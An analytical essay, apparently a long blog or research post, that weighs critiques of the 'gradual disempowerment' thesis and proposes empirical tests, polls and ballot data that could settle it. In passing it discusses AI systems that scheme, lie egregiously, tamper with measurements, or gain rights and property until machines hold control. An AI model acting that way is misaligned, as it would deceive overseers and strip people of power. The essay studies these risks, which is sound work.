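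Four days after Greenblatt's post, Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agreed that representatives, which the 2025 paper had also recommended, would help at the margin. But he objected that corporations and states will have AI of their own and can pay for much more of it. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but can still outsmart them because they are human. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the most powerful corporate one. Even if the company's systems were more numerous but no cleverer, they could share information and plans, while millions of personal representatives with different goals would struggle to work together. Kulveit concluded that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

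A commenter asked him why companies would do things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. This is the right question, because unequal representatives could explain how most people lose to the owners of large companies, but not how the owners lose too.

Other work has looked at cases between full alignment and open revolt. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), written with advice from four of the paper's authors, studies how people could permanently lose power even if they could still switch off their AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from later in 2025, finds the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated" but takes seriously a version in which AI is moderately misaligned and doesn't seek power. Greenblatt's two cases leave little room for such an AI, which might be reliable enough for companies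 to use everywhere but still be a poor judge of what its user would want in twenty years.

### What could settle the dispute

#### A permanent or a one-time cost

Developers could report, for each new generation of models, how long safety work delayed the release, how much the safeguards reduced performance, and how much they spent checking that the model was aligned. If all three measures fell close to zero over three generations while outside auditors kept finding the models aligned, that would favour Greenblatt. If they stayed at the same fraction of the total, that would favour Krueger.

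Companies could start publishing these figures now, but neither side would have to accept the early results. Krueger could say that low costs only show that companies are skipping the checks, as he predicts. Greenblatt could say that the cost will disappear once AI systems are good enough to help align their successors. The figures would be much stronger evidence once AI does most alignment research, and both sides could agree today on what they expect the figures to show then.

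#### Whether people get good AI representation

Greenblatt said it would be a crux if the authors thought AIs were unlikely to represent people well. Kulveit's impression in early 2025 was that developers weren't aligning AI to individual people and that nobody was seriously trying to.

Auditors could test loyalty by giving personal assistants tasks in which the user's interests conflict with those of the AI company, an employer or the government, and counting how often the assistant tells the user about the conflict. Researchers could test strength by having a cheap model and an expensive one bargain over $100 many times, swapping roles, and then repeating this with a larger gap between the models. Kulveit's worry would look weaker if the cheap model still got nearly $50 when the gap was large. If its share fell steadily as the gap grew, AI representatives would mostly protect people who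 could afford the best ones.

Both tests are possible with current models. Kulveit's research group, ACS, began experiments on how AI systems bargain but cut them to almost nothing for lack of funding. He thinks anyone who expects good things from AI representatives should be extremely curious about the results, so he would presumably count them as evidence. Greenblatt might give them less weight, because a shareholder with a mediocre AI adviser still has a vote. He would have more reason to change his mind if these advisers repeatedly failed to warn shareholders and voters that they were losing control of an organisation, even though better systems had predicted this.

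#### How costly it is to coordinate

Duvenaud's empirical crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to be the first to make binding threats. The weaker ones might also reject any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

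Suppose a treaty needs all ten governments to sign, and each signs independently with a probability of 95%. The chance of a treaty is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If better advice raises each government's probability to 99%, the chance of a treaty rises to 90%. If more cunning diplomacy lowers each probability to 80%, it falls to 11%. Researchers could test whether newer AI models make agreement more or less likely by having successive generations play the same arms-race game, with the same payoffs, and recording how often the group reaches an agreement and keeps it. A more realistic test would come when governments or companies use AI to negotiate limits that others can verify.

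A rising success rate should change Duvenaud's view, since he named the question himself. A falling one would do little to change Greenblatt's, because although he allows that problems requiring coordination might be an exception to his optimism about advice, his main argument is that selfish people with aligned AI will keep power without coordinating. Refuting that would take a case in which well-advised owners and directors each tried to keep their own power, their AI did as they asked, and control still passed to a system that none of them could direct. Greenblatt grants that this is possible in principle but says he hasn't seen a plausible account of how it would happen. A case at a single company wouldn't settle what happens to humanity, but it would give him the example he finds missing.

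## What other critics predict instead

Greenblatt expected some humans to stay in charge, and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, made a similar prediction in a comment on the same LessWrong post. Roger agreed with the post's starting point, implicit alignment, but he thinks the dynamics in the paper would more likely concentrate power in some humans, or in more straightforwardly misaligned AI systems, than leave every human without power.

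### Roger's three conditions

Roger's prediction depends on three features of today's world that he expects to last:

- **Baseline alignment.** Developers who want to can easily stop their AI systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements. Some systems will still do it, much as some companies do now, but an AI "police" keeps it fairly rare.
- **No strong AI rights before full alignment.** No powerful society gives very productive AI systems human-like rights, and in particular strong property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values. A business run entirely by AI might have the same legal status as a company, but humans would own its surplus.
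- **No hot global war.** People never find themselves in a situation where a war that could destroy humanity, or consume all its resources forever, looks like a good idea.

If all three hold, Roger expects that humans will still own capital, know what their AI is doing and be able to redirect it. Politicians would notice if an automated state produced terrible living conditions, and could change it. People would still choose which culture they consume. He worries about AI that manipulates its audience, but guesses that people would notice before it was too late.

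He gives probabilities only for the first condition. He puts the chance that AI capable of replacing humans will scheme, or hide its real aims while working towards them, at perhaps 20%. He gives another 10% or so to AI that doesn't scheme but lies egregiously even though developers make some effort to prevent it. If the 10% applies only to futures without scheming, the chance that the first condition fails is

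0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%

Roger says only that the three conditions together are "somewhat unlikely" to be false. If the other two each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold, and so that his reassuring picture applies, is 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%. He also accepts the paper's point about permanence, since he thinks the feedback loops it describes would make a lost condition hard to restore.

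The third condition adds less to the argument than the others. Roger concedes that it may assume the conclusion, because ruling out ruinous wars already rules out one of the main ways to lose everything. He responds that states might start such a war simply because they feared falling behind a rival, which would be a catastrophe with or without gradual disempowerment.

Roger would be wrong if all three conditions held and shareholders, officials and dictators lost their power along with everyone else. Forecasts that combine this outcome with concentration of power can't be used to test his prediction. Another commenter, for example, gave about a 40% probability to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy. Both that forecast and Roger's would come true if a few hundred people ended up owning everything.

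### Which condition would fail first?

In a reply to Roger, Raymond Douglas said he could picture serious disempowerment without any of the three conditions fully breaking down, but he expected AI rights to be the most important of them and the first to start breaking down, in practice if not in law. He added that his co-authors might not agree with everything in his reply.

This is one of the few predictions in the literature about the order of events. It needs no date, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and an outsider could score it once the first condition fails.

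One commenter gave a good reason to expect the law to hold: AI systems with rights would cost more to use, so companies have little reason to want them. But this argument doesn't apply to control in practice, because a company saves money by not checking how its AI spends the budget, and it can do so without giving the AI any rights.

Douglas pointed out that owners already know little about their companies. He has very little sense of what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and his impression is that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their own. Roger agreed but didn't think this mattered much, because companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He presumed AI-run companies would also pay most of their surplus to their owners, who could spend it on art or anything else they wanted. He thought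 something else bad would have to happen for this to go wrong for everyone, but he wasn't sure what.

Douglas and Roger are talking about different things. An owner can know what the company is doing, receive its profits, or be able to change its course, and can have any one of these without the others. Owners are already often unaware of what their companies are doing, so their ignorance can't be the sign that AI has gained rights in practice. Losing the profits can't be the sign either, because dividends might keep arriving long after the owner had lost any say. In that case, Douglas could say that the condition had broken and Roger could say that it had held.

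A fair test would therefore look at whether owners succeed when they try to change something. Counting how often they overrule their AI wouldn't be enough, because satisfied owners have no reason to try. Suppose regulators recorded every attempt by the owners of AI-run companies to overrule, replace or switch off the system in charge. The order Douglas predicts would be right if more than half of these attempts failed in some major economy while AI systems there were still broadly honest and no world war had begun. It would be wrong if developers first lost the ability to stop their systems from lying, or if the war came first.

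Even a correct order would be only modest evidence for Douglas's view, because someone who knew nothing about the subject would pick the right condition out of three a third of the time. If Douglas had been 60% confident (he gave no number), a correct pick would be only 1.8 times as likely on his view as by chance. And if no condition ever broke, he could still say that disempowerment doesn't require one to break.

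Another commenter suggested nearly the opposite order, in which AI systems would take some countries by force and other countries would then surrender without a fight. The commenter drew on the history of monarchy, where British kings agreed to give up their remaining powers peacefully after Louis XVI resisted his Assembly and was executed. On this view, the first sign of trouble would be a violent takeover, whereas on Douglas's it would be a profitable company that its owners could no longer steer.

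### Jedlička's missing brakes

Roger and Douglas are mostly concerned with owners and officials. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks what everyone else would be doing. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses.

The main complaint is that both scenarios include only positive feedback, in which harm causes more harm, and leave out negative feedback, such as protests, strikes and new laws that grow stronger as the harm does. Jedlička thinks this treats people as onlookers, and that a smooth transition to a society ruled by technology is unlikely, at least without attempts at significant revolt.

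This is a little unfair to the 2025 paper, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They expect companies to sway public opinion, and they think a state equipped with AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. So the two sides disagree more about whether resistance will work than about whether people will resist.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI but doesn't say what would refute them, so the last column of this table is an inference.

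| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right | Opposition follows measured harm and ignores rumours and headlines |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | People who lose from AI organise against it, and people who depend on it organise to defend it | AI displaces many workers without compensation, and no lasting movement forms on either side |
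| Path dependence and lock-in | Early choices about AI become hard to undo | Countries and companies switch systems and rules cheaply, even years later |
| Divergence between regimes | The US, the EU and China adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways | All three end up with similar levels of automation and similar rules at about the same time |
| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI and defend it, while others feel that it limits their freedom and fight it | Most people stay indifferent even when AI is part of their family life |

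The first mechanism works like a bank run, in which even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues that when a company announces layoffs, whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI caused them.

The second mechanism has the most historical precedent. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička admits that the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance works. Resistance might achieve more this time because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also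 imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose job depends on the industry.

Lock-in is a doubtful objection to gradual disempowerment because its effect depends on what gets locked in. Jedlička's example is railway gauges, which Parliament set for Great Britain in an 1846 act and which were hard to change afterwards. Locking in rules that kept people in charge would protect them, but if a country's ministries and companies locked in their dependence on AI, people's loss of influence would become permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

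The fourth mechanism conflicts with the thesis most directly, because Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global. Jedlička thinks the EU, with its stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses better than the US. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Countries would then diverge, but only temporarily. To test this, we would have to see whether the more cautious countries stayed cautious and kept their share of the world economy.

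### Could Jedlička's account fail?

Most of the mechanisms come in opposing pairs, which makes them hard to refute. For example, attachment would explain people growing fond of AI, and reactance would explain them turning against it. Jedlička cites a study in which young children became attached to non-verbal robots within days, and infers that bonds with more capable robots might be stronger. But under the same theory, children raised by such robots could rebel against them. Any survey result will fit the theory unless someone says beforehand which response will dominate, and among whom.

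Jedlička leaves the outcomes just as open. An uprising might stop AI development, provoke a counter-revolution or, if the authorities crushed it, strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also sets no deadline, allowing that the future could look like gradual disempowerment "for an extended period" until unrest erupts seemingly out of nowhere. Thirty years of declining human influence without unrest would therefore not refute the account, although this is what Kulveit and colleagues expect.

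Jedlička acknowledges that the framework expands the range of scenarios and is not a complete predictive model, and that both the timing and the character of a strong social response are hard to predict. Jedlička therefore can't claim to have a more testable theory than the one under criticism. The argument mainly lowers confidence in any single smooth path.

The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title could become the most useful prediction. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms everything, for instance because AI systems start rapidly improving themselves. Jedlička proposes that society might change course before that point because people expect it. A social singularity happens when these responses become strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, which takes more than protest or regulatory delay alone.

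This still needs a threshold for "redirect". One possible threshold is that governments responsible for most of the world's computing power stop their companies from training larger models for at least two years, and do so mainly because of public pressure. If AI took over most paid work and nothing like this had happened, Jedlička's emphasis on resistance would look mistaken.

If a movement stopped AI from replacing people, Jedlička would be right about the future, but that might not refute gradual disempowerment, because the 2025 paper's conditional predictions would remain untested.

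### The votes against data centres

People in the United States have begun to resist, mostly by opposing data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them and favoured limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, breaks down the results for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Grouped by what they do, they look like this:

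| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits, such as a requirement for voter approval | 5 |
| Rejected rezonings and other steps that would have helped data centres | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for new developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

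The result is lopsided, but voters stopped less than "40 of 41" suggests. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, and three set limits that last only six months. The other 28 are binding and last longer, and five of them are complete bans.

The places that voted weren't a random sample either. In September, Byrne (2026) found in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* that citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures then listed for the year on the ballot. Ohio alone accounted for 20. Towns where nobody minded a data centre had no reason to collect signatures, so we can't infer from these votes how an average town would have voted. But the petitions are good evidence of mobilisation, because somebody had to organise them.

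By 13 November, voters had backed limits on data centres in 46 of the 47 measures decided so far that year (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Opponents of data centres then lost a vote on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for one (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Residents had petitioned for the vote after the city council approved the financing in July.

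Clarksville might be an early example of lock-in or countermobilisation, since construction had begun and a town may come to want a project it already has. But the vote concerned only the financing, and McCauley notes that it didn't directly decide whether the data centre would be built. It therefore isn't comparable with a ban in a town that has no data centre yet.

#### What the polls add

Polls avoid the problem of self-selected towns. In a national survey published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten also thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, according to the pollsters' summary (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is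 developing too fast*).

These answers are closer to the subject of gradual disempowerment than the local votes are. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters' stated worries about data centres include water, electricity, noise and land use. Someone could vote against a local data centre for these reasons and still be happy for AI to run the economy from data centres elsewhere.

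The evidence supports Jedlička's claim that people won't simply watch, but only weakly, because the campaigns were already under way when the critique appeared in August 2026. Four measures had gone to a vote by September, and all four results were against data centres. A believer in gradual disempowerment could also have expected some protest at this stage. If Jedlička would have given a wave of organised opposition a 90% chance and Kulveit and colleagues 70%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 in Jedlička's favour.

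The votes also fit one of Roger's expectations. He asked what would stop politicians from winning elections by promising to end an obviously terrible AI policy. Sherrod Brown made data centres a main issue in Ohio's Senate race, called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. But his party, the Democrats, gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures in the same elections, so Brown might have won without the issue.

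### Why resistance is not yet retained influence

These votes show that local democracy works today, which both sides already believed, but they don't prove that people still control the future of AI. American towns still depend on their residents' work and taxes, so implicit alignment is still in place. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people's influence will weaken *after* this dependence falls, so they would also expect votes to succeed before then.

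Influence over where companies build is also much narrower than influence over what AI does. A town that bans data centres can't stop a local employer from replacing its staff with AI that runs in another state, and it can't easily reduce the total amount of building. Suppose a company is willing to build in any of 100 towns, and each has a 98% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the company would still find a site 87% of the time, even though nearly every town would refuse.

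A wave of local bans fits the 2025 paper's prediction that limits on AI will serve mostly as stopgaps. If companies build elsewhere, or persuade state legislatures to override the bans, that prediction will have been right. If the bans survive for five years, a defender of the paper can still say that stopgaps sometimes last that long.

To prevent this, proponents would need to say how long a limit must last, and what it must achieve, before it stops being a stopgap. Comparing the total computing capacity companies build with what they had planned is a better measure than counting the bans still in force, since a ban can last for decades in a town where nobody wants to build. If local and state limits kept American capacity below half of companies' published plans for ten years, while demand for AI stayed high, that would count against the stopgap claim. If capacity met the plans but moved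 to places with fewer restrictions, that would support the claim.

National policy is a more direct test of influence than local votes, because a national government can slow AI development in a way that a town can't. In October 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but President Trump opposed slowing it down because he feared China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, and that few people thought either party was better on the issue. Voters who want a slower pace may therefore struggle to express that preference by changing the party in power.

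Governments ignored majorities on many subjects long before AI, so a gap between majority opinion and AI policy is not yet a sign of disempowerment. Researchers would need to compare how often the government acted within, say, four years on AI and on other issues where similar majorities wanted change. If it acted about as often on AI, people would have kept their usual influence over the issue most relevant to disempowerment. If it acted much less often on AI, and the difference grew as the government came to depend more on AI companies for revenue, that would be evidence for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

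## How proponents answered requests for specifics

Roger, Rob Wiblin and others asked proponents to be more specific. Some wanted a concrete scenario showing step by step how people lose power, and some wanted measurable evidence that people are losing it. A sceptic could also ask for a falsifier, which would be more useful than either, because an unfalsifiable claim can still come with a good scenario and worrying statistics.

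| Request | Who asked | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| A concrete scenario | Roger on LessWrong, and Wiblin for 80,000 Hours | A likely first step from Douglas, and most of a story from Duvenaud |
| Measurable evidence | Roger and Wiblin | Plans for indicators, a few examples, and a warning that the obvious measures cut both ways |
| A falsifier | Neither of them directly | Some conditions that Duvenaud gave in reply to Greenblatt |

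### Roger's request for a story

In his first comment, Roger wanted the paper to be more concrete about its scenarios and its empirical claims. After Douglas replied, Roger asked more specifically for a simple caricature of a scenario in which each step feels plausible and power ends up with AI systems, not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. In this scenario, the AI systems would colonise the stars in pursuit of values that no human endorses, while the remaining humans slowly starved.

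The last requirement, that the owners lose too, makes the task hard. It is easy to write a story in which most people lose their jobs and then their political influence while a few hundred owners keep everything, but Roger already thought this kind of outcome was more likely. He asked in particular how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. He also asked why, if the media had visibly brainwashed a tenth of the population into preferring golden statues of AI gods to food, the other nine tenths wouldn't learn from the example.

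Roger was asking for one coherent story, however unlikely, rather than a forecast. Another essay, on defending the world against out-of-control AI, had persuaded him that one bad outcome was at least vaguely plausible because it told a concrete story. He called this an existence proof.

Douglas replied before Roger made the request in this form, so it would be unfair to treat his reply as a failed answer. It does contain parts of a story, in which AI systems first gain rights in practice and owners don't understand their own companies. Douglas also remarked that some politicians already leave systems in place despite their bad consequences, which partly answers why voters might not be rescued in time. But he didn't explain how owners who know little would end up receiving nothing.

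Douglas also acknowledged that the paper says little about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. A decent part of his interest in the subject comes from thinking that it makes a takeover more likely, much as races between developers do. That claim is easier to defend than the paper's main claim, which is that the catastrophe could happen without a takeover. If the risk of a takeover were 10% with people firmly in charge of their institutions and 20% otherwise, gradual disempowerment would matter a great deal even if it never left people completely disempowered. But a story that ends in a takeover wouldn't support the main claim.

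### Duvenaud's story

When Wiblin asked for specific scenarios in August 2025, Duvenaud began with the mixed course described earlier, in which a gradual weakening ends in a coup. Over the rest of the interview he also described most of a slower story. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Machines become so much better than people that employing a human surgeon seems as irresponsible as letting a child operate.
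2. The profits go to people at first, but only to some of them. Duvenaud's example is that an ordinary saver in 2025 couldn't directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI.
3. Many people live on a basic income. They can get ahead only by lobbying for larger payments, so they become full-time activists, and governments that no longer need them at work restrict protest.
4. AI systems acquire rights and property, with the help of people who love them or have little to lose by siding with them.
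5. People live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling.
6. Land or energy runs short. A family with an acre of land now seems "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings, and taxes or public opinion push the family out.

This account is much closer to what Roger wanted, and it ends with machines in control. Its weakest point, which Roger had identified, is explaining why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't.

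Even a small rent could make people rich in anything that machines can make more of. If people received 0.1% of the income of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, they would have as much in total as the whole world earns now. But the supply of land is fixed. If everyone, human or machine, spent the same fraction of their income on land, people could afford about 0.1% of it, an area roughly the size of Bangladesh for all of humanity. So the story can still hold despite the objection about rent, but only if machines want the same land and none of it is reserved for people.

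Wiblin suggested that by then people would surely have agreed on a human share of the Earth, which would be a tiny loss to the machines compared with the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who could make such a deal. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government could promise to protect the jungle, but if the city grows piecemeal, whoever lives at the edge always has a reason to take a little more.

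He expects AI to make coordination easier eventually, so for him a lot depends on whether this happens before or after people lose their influence. Step 6 of the story would be seriously in doubt if the great powers agreed on, and could enforce, a permanent human share of land and energy while voters could still remove their governments.

A story can also be improbable when each step feels plausible. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has a 26% chance. If five of the steps have a 90% chance but AI systems acquiring property has only a 20% chance, the whole story has a 12% chance. Duvenaud said that all this is so fuzzy and far in the future that any particular scenario sounds a bit far-fetched. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a forecast, but Roger had asked for much less.

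Wiblin proposed mapping perhaps half a dozen scenarios that a decent number of people find plausible, and Duvenaud agreed that this kind of work should come first. He and his co-authors were already helping Gideon Futerman with a more detailed account, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, which came out the same year. It covers many paths, whereas Roger had asked for one he could check step by step.

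### Examples that both sides can use

Besides the planned index and Douglas's research agenda on indicators, proponents offered some examples from current events. When asked whether cultural disempowerment had begun, Duvenaud pointed to OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. So many users had formed intense relationships with the older model that the company couldn't ignore the outcry.

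Wiblin didn't see how this showed disempowerment, and Duvenaud conceded that in itself it didn't, because people had wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He worried that later, as people make fewer of the decisions, their wishes would have less effect on which models survive.

The episode could equally be evidence that customers have influence, since they made one of the largest AI companies change its plans. Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by following what happens to later models. If companies kept some models running mainly because other AI systems used them, and human complaints made no difference, that would fit Duvenaud's prediction. It would count against the prediction if customers could still keep a model running or get one shut down.

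Duvenaud's examples about the state come from Canada. He thinks public health officials would have preferred longer COVID-19 lockdowns, and that the government ended them because it needed people to run the economy. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods because of the fire risk but allowed industrial activity to continue. He takes these cases to show that governments protect the freedoms they need and are quick to remove others.

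These examples are at least about the right mechanism. But a government that cared only about its residents might also have closed the footpaths before the sawmills, because most people would rather give up walking there than lose their income. A better comparison would use activities that people value highly but the economy doesn't need, such as visiting a dying relative. If governments restricted these for longer than work with a similar risk of infection, that would support Duvenaud's view, and there are enough records from the pandemic to check this.

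Duvenaud also had an example to address why owners wouldn't coordinate to save themselves. The leaders of several AI companies accepted that AI was an existential risk, and each responded by joining the race. He argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist because these people couldn't get along on exactly this issue. This is better evidence than the other examples, because it concerns people whom Roger would expect to stay in power. But competing had made them richer and more influential, so the example doesn't show what they would do once they risked losing their companies by competing.

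### Duvenaud's conditions

In his replies to Greenblatt on LessWrong, Duvenaud came closest to saying how the thesis could fail. He said that the paper concerns a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. He thought a good objection would be that things will change faster than this. He also accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough.

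| Condition or concession | Effect on the thesis | What Duvenaud left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Technological unemployment is sustained | The thesis doesn't apply if most people keep working | How many people lose their work, and for how long |
| No breakthrough in alignment | It doesn't apply if there is one | What counts as a breakthrough |
| No breakthrough in cooperation | It doesn't apply if there is one | Who has to cooperate, and on what |
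| Change isn't much faster | The scenario has no time to play out | How fast is too fast |
| Alignment with designers' intentions might be enough | The thesis would be wrong on a central point | How likely this is |

Only the last row describes a way the thesis could be wrong, while the first four describe ways it could go untested. If people keep their jobs, or a sudden takeover comes first, we will never find out whether slow replacement would have taken away their influence.

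"Breakthrough" is the most problematic of the undefined words because, as with the paper's "by default", a defender could use it to explain away any good outcome, in this case by crediting the outcome to a breakthrough. Proponents might say that a treaty limiting AI counts as cooperation if it includes both the United States and China, allows inspections and lasts five years.

Definitions like this turn Duvenaud's summary into a falsifier. Suppose that for ten years, automation keeps the share of adults aged 25 to 54 with paid work below half in some democracy, there is no such treaty, and audits find AI systems no better aligned than they were in 2025. If the government still adopted policies with majority support as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. All these numbers could be changed, and the test doesn't require predicting when the ten years will begin.

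The objection about speed also has to be stated in years. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment thesis still count Benjamin Todd's 5 to 10 years as gradual disempowerment. In the fastest of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years, and it is unclear whether Duvenaud would regard that as his scenario or as an alternative to it.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a big jump in capabilities would be a recipe for good outcomes if everybody got it on the same day and asked their AI what to do for the good of humanity. But he expects better AI to spread gradually, reaching people roughly in order of how powerful they already are. This is easy to check by recording, for each new generation of models, how many months pass between the first use inside a company or government and release to the public. If the delay kept shrinking towards zero, he would lose one reason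 for pessimism.

### The objections in the conference version

Kulveit and colleagues took a firmer position in the lay summary of the paper's conference version, published in July 2025, than Duvenaud had on LessWrong. They wrote that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". The six authors may disagree, but critics need to know which position to test.

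Duvenaud's later estimate of a 70% to 80% chance of doom limits how much he can have been conceding. On that estimate, the chance that developers achieve alignment with designers' intentions and that this is enough to prevent doom can't be higher than 20% to 30%. Someone who shared his estimate and gave developers a 50% chance of achieving such alignment could put the chance that it is enough at no more than 40% to 60%.

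In the lay summary, Kulveit and colleagues also answer two objections. One is that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply "Not necessarily", and point again to the growing influence of companies. This reply commits them to very little, since it would be true even if people usually succeeded in stopping it.

The other objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. The authors give a much bolder reply to this one, arguing that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". The word "only" makes the claim one historians can test today, by looking for institutions that reliably serve people they don't need.

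State pensions are a possible counterexample, since governments spend heavily on people who have stopped working. A defender can reply that pensioners vote, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to need one. Foreign aid is a clearer case, because the recipients neither pay taxes nor vote in the donor country. Rich countries have given aid for decades, which counts against "only", but they give a very small part of their income. If people depended on AI-run economies in the same way, they might receive something indefinitely but have little say over how much. That would be relative disempowerment, and the aid record suggests it could be stable.

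### Continuing a trend or breaking with the past

Kulveit mainly replied to critics, including Greenblatt, that they overrate how much control individuals have today. He added that in some plausible futures, companies and states keep their power for longer than humans do. Duvenaud agrees that human control over states is already very weak.

This makes it easier to believe that presidents and owners could lose control, but harder to measure the loss. If voters have little control now and live well anyway, finding that they have little control in 2040 would not show a change. This is another reason to measure separately how much institutions depend on people.

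In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter used the same observation against the thesis. The commenter argued that a majority in a liberal democracy already can't reliably make a company switch off a particular AI model, because of legal protections, and that power is already concentrated in few hands for reasons that have little to do with AI. Another participant thought that a supermajority could usually get its way through Congress if it cared enough.

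A proponent replied that the process looks older if we include other technologies for processing information and modelling people, which help turn money into influence. The proponent tentatively gave algorithmic trading and marketing as examples. The proponent added that some believers, including themselves, see gradual disempowerment as the continuation of historical trends, while others, such as Duvenaud, would stress that things change once humans become redundant.

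The two camps should react differently to the same evidence. Suppose researchers measured how closely policy follows public opinion:

| Finding | If a trend is continuing | If a break comes with redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy followed opinion less and less from 2000 to 2025 | Expected | Neither expected nor ruled out |
| Policy followed opinion as closely in 2025 as in 2000 | Counts against | Expected |
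| AI does most work, and the decline continues at its old slow pace | Expected | Counts against |
| AI does most work, and policy follows opinion as closely as before | Counts against | Counts strongly against |

Suppose someone who believes in a trend gives the second finding a 15% chance, and someone who believes in a break gives it 60%. If that finding is observed, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of a break, so a proponent who had been evenly split between the two versions should put 80% on a break and stop citing algorithmic trading as an early sign. A proponent who hadn't chosen in advance could explain a decline as the trend and a lack of decline as what happens before the break.

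People who believe in a break should care more about times when states' need for people rose or fell. Duvenaud repeats an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe in which eighteenth-century Prussia began to educate its citizens because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. Elites resisted, but competition forced them to go along. Duvenaud takes this as evidence that the same thing could happen in reverse.

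A partial reversal has already happened in many European countries, which ended conscription after the Cold War and now need far fewer citizens in their armies. If those governments became less responsive than the ones that kept the draft, that would support the idea of a break. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, for the same reason as in the oil states: the governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes.

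Duvenaud's views don't belong entirely to one camp. He told 80,000 Hours that gradual disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways, which fits the view that it is a trend.

### What would change their minds

Wiblin came closest to asking Duvenaud what would change his mind when he asked for the strongest argument for not worrying. Duvenaud answered with two common arguments and his reasons for rejecting them. But Duvenaud mentioned other things in the interview that would make him less afraid.

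One is that people are still needed. If humans were still indispensable in some important roles, he wouldn't be very scared even of a government run by machines. He would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need him. So he doesn't see machines in high office as evidence of disaster by itself, and a critic who wants to persuade him should look for roles that will keep needing people.

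Another possible crux is open-source AI, which people can run on their own computers. Duvenaud expects governments to insist on controlling what AI systems will do for citizens, so he thinks an AI system may be loyal to its users only if they physically own it. His estimate of doom would fall "substantially" if someone found a way to give everyone such systems while preventing their use for terrorism or seizing power. This would be a proper crux if he gave a number. A fall from 75% to 60% would mean that he sees open-source AI as a useful precaution, while a fall to 20% would mean that most of his pessimism is about who controls the software.

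Kulveit volunteered some evidence against one of his own worries. He fears that if people with conflicting values let AI work out what those values imply, the process could end almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. But he noted on LessWrong that existing systems already do a lot of this, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane, and concluded that we might get lucky. Researchers could ask people to judge such results after a month's reflection and check whether approval falls as the models become more capable.

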